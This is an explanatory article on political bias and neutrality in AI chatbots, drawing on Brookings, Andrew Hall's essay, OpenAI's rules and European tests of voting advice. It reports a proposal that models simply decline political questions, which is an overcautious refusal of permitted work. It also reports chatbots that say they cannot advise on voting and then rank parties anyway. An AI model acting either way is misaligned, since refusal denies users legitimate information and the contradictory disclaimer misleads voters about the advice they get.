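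There is a reasonable case for such a rule. A government agency shouldn't use public money to give citizens answers that favour one party, and developers have sometimes distorted facts to pursue social aims. Google's Gemini once produced historically inaccurate pictures of America's founders and of Nazis, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias in training.

The order's definition of bias creates a difficulty. According to Brookings, the order's examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". These ideas are disputed, but they also raise factual questions, such as whether employers treat identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name. An agency's chatbot should be able to report what studies have found on such questions without anyone first deciding that the subject is ideological.

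Brookings found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved to the right under political pressure, and Grok still came out on the left in one of the two quizzes. But companies do seem keen to show that they are neutral. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic published its even-handedness results while the administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

### Should a model give a verdict?

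The order requires both truth and neutrality. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study of Japan's election, argues in Free Systems that the two differ and that a model has to identify which one a question calls for. For example, whether tax cuts produce enough growth to replace the lost revenue is a question of fact, while whether the wealthy should pay more tax depends on values as well as facts.

On the factual question, a cautious assistant could report only that supporters of tax cuts say yes and opponents say no. The best argument for this is that a few models now answer questions for a very large number of people, so a wrong verdict from one of them misleads far more people than a newspaper columnist could. Readers who see both arguments have a chance to notice a mistake. OpenAI expresses a similar concern when it writes that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

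But someone who gets that answer learns little. By most economists' estimates, recent US tax cuts did not pay for themselves, although a cut from a very high rate might. Critics of balance would rightly call it false balance to leave this out. Hall wants the model to weigh in and cite the best research, even if the user won't like the result. OpenAI's rule for factual questions leads to much the same answer, so Hall and OpenAI are closer on this point than Hall's essay suggests.

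They disagree more about how to treat what politicians say about themselves. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 about a congressional race in Florida, it reported that one candidate cared about affordability, based on the candidate's own word. Hall wants the model to check the candidate's voting record, look for evidence that the proposals would work, and point out where the record differs from the rhetoric. Otherwise, Hall argues, any campaign with a competent web team can manipulate the model's answers by publishing pages that sound good.

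This is a strong argument, given how often assistants cite campaign sites, but it is hard for a model to put into practice. A first-time candidate has no voting record, and there may be few independent reports on small races. Hall says the model should then disclose that it doesn't have enough information. Choosing which claims to check creates a subtler problem. If the model checked Republicans' promises more often than Democrats', the overall result would be slanted even if every check were accurate.

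Critics of false balance can also go too far. Evidence that tax cuts lose revenue doesn't show that a particular cut was a mistake, since a voter may think lower taxes are worth a larger deficit. If an assistant treated the policy question as settled because the revenue question mostly is, it would be taking a side.

Others ask who gets to decide that a question is settled, and an exchange from July 2025 shows why. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called this an "idiotic response". The next day a new version answered that the threat was low birth rates. The question has no settled answer, but Grok presented Musk's preferred view to users as if it were neutral.

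Consulting the public doesn't fully settle what objectivity requires. When OpenAI asked people about its rules, they largely agreed with the principle of objectivity but agreed less about political content and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Guidance on objectivity matters most in these cases.

A model still has to judge whether a question is settled, because treating every question as open helps whichever side has the weaker evidence. It can make that judgment easier to check by stating who reached the conclusion. Readers can look for flaws in the evidence more easily if the model writes "Government forecasters and most academic studies estimate that the tax cut lost revenue" rather than "It is settled that tax cuts lose revenue."

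There is much less disagreement about whether a chatbot should give a verdict on higher taxes for the wealthy. OpenAI's sample answer lists extra revenue and fairness as reasons for them, and lost investment and tax avoidance as reasons against, but draws no conclusion. Hall would also leave the choice to the user. The usual complaint about false balance doesn't apply, because no study can establish how much growth a fairer society is worth.

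The sample answer includes opponents' claim that higher taxes could discourage investment, but it omits evidence on whether they do, or by how much. Researchers have tried to measure this, and their estimates would help voters who care about equality as well as those who care about growth. An assistant that includes these estimates should also include evidence on supporters' claims about revenue, so that it tests both sides' claims.

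Hall also wants models to accept the values users declare and not infer others from, say, their age or background. But many voters haven't worked out what they think about tax. A commenter on Hall's essay suggested that the assistant ask them about the issues on which candidates differ. This seems sensible, but the choice of questions could push a voter towards one party.

Brookings, citing researchers at Stanford, argues that true neutrality is impossible, partly because even a moderate position is political. That is probably right, but some answers are fairer than others. Those researchers suggest, as one remedy, that models decline political questions. In its rules, OpenAI rejects this for subjects that are merely controversial, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising topic implicitly supports the status quo.

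### Europe's debate about voting advice

European critics have concentrated on chatbots that tell people which party to choose. In a 2025 test, the Dutch privacy regulator found that chatbots favoured the same two parties. Several other parties almost never appeared, even when the test voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. The regulator warned voters against using chatbots to choose a party, and its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that they "consistently fail" as a voting aid.

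In a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens, 10% said they were likely to ask a chatbot for advice on candidates, parties or election issues, as did 17% of those under 35. *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?* (de León, Votta and colleagues) estimates that this could mean 1.8 million people. That appears to be a tenth of the entire population, including children, so the number of voters would be lower.

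The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group known as Liberties, ran a similar test during Hungary's 2026 election and published its proposals in July. Simon explains in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that the researchers used questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting guide, to create five sets of views, each exactly matching one party's positions. They gave each set to ChatGPT and Gemini, asking each chatbot ten times for a recommendation and ten times for percentage matches, which produced 200 answers.

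Both chatbots often failed to pick the matching party. They usually picked Fidesz, the governing party, for voters with its views, but often picked other parties for voters with the views of its main challenger, Tisza. Repeating the same prompt could also produce quite different percentages. Tisza went on to win two-thirds of the seats, and Liberties doesn't claim that the chatbots affected the outcome.

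The chatbots often first said they couldn't tell anyone how to vote, then ranked the parties anyway. Simon suggests this disclaimer may have made the advice seem more trustworthy.

Liberties wants companies to stop giving personalised voting advice unless they can meet high standards of accuracy, consistency, transparency and accountability. Until then, it wants chatbots to direct people to official election sites and established voting guides. Hall's plan for a better adviser is nearly the opposite, but the two could be compatible, because Hall also admires the European guides and a chatbot that met Liberties' standards could do what Hall wants.

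Liberties also sees a gap between two European Union laws. The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce foreseeable harms, including harm to democratic processes. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks to public debate and elections. A chatbot that searches the web works partly like a search engine, but it also writes a personal answer, so it doesn't fit neatly into that act's categories. Liberties wants regulators to treat chatbots as "democratic-impact systems" when they can influence how people vote, and to develop safeguards for those that provide political information or advice.

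The wider safeguards would matter more for search summaries than the restriction on voting advice would. A ban on party recommendations wouldn't affect an answer about what a 90-night limit on short-term lets would do. Simon's article doesn't specify what the safeguards for political information would require. They could include naming sources with a stake in the issue in the text, which regulators could check without deciding which side is right.
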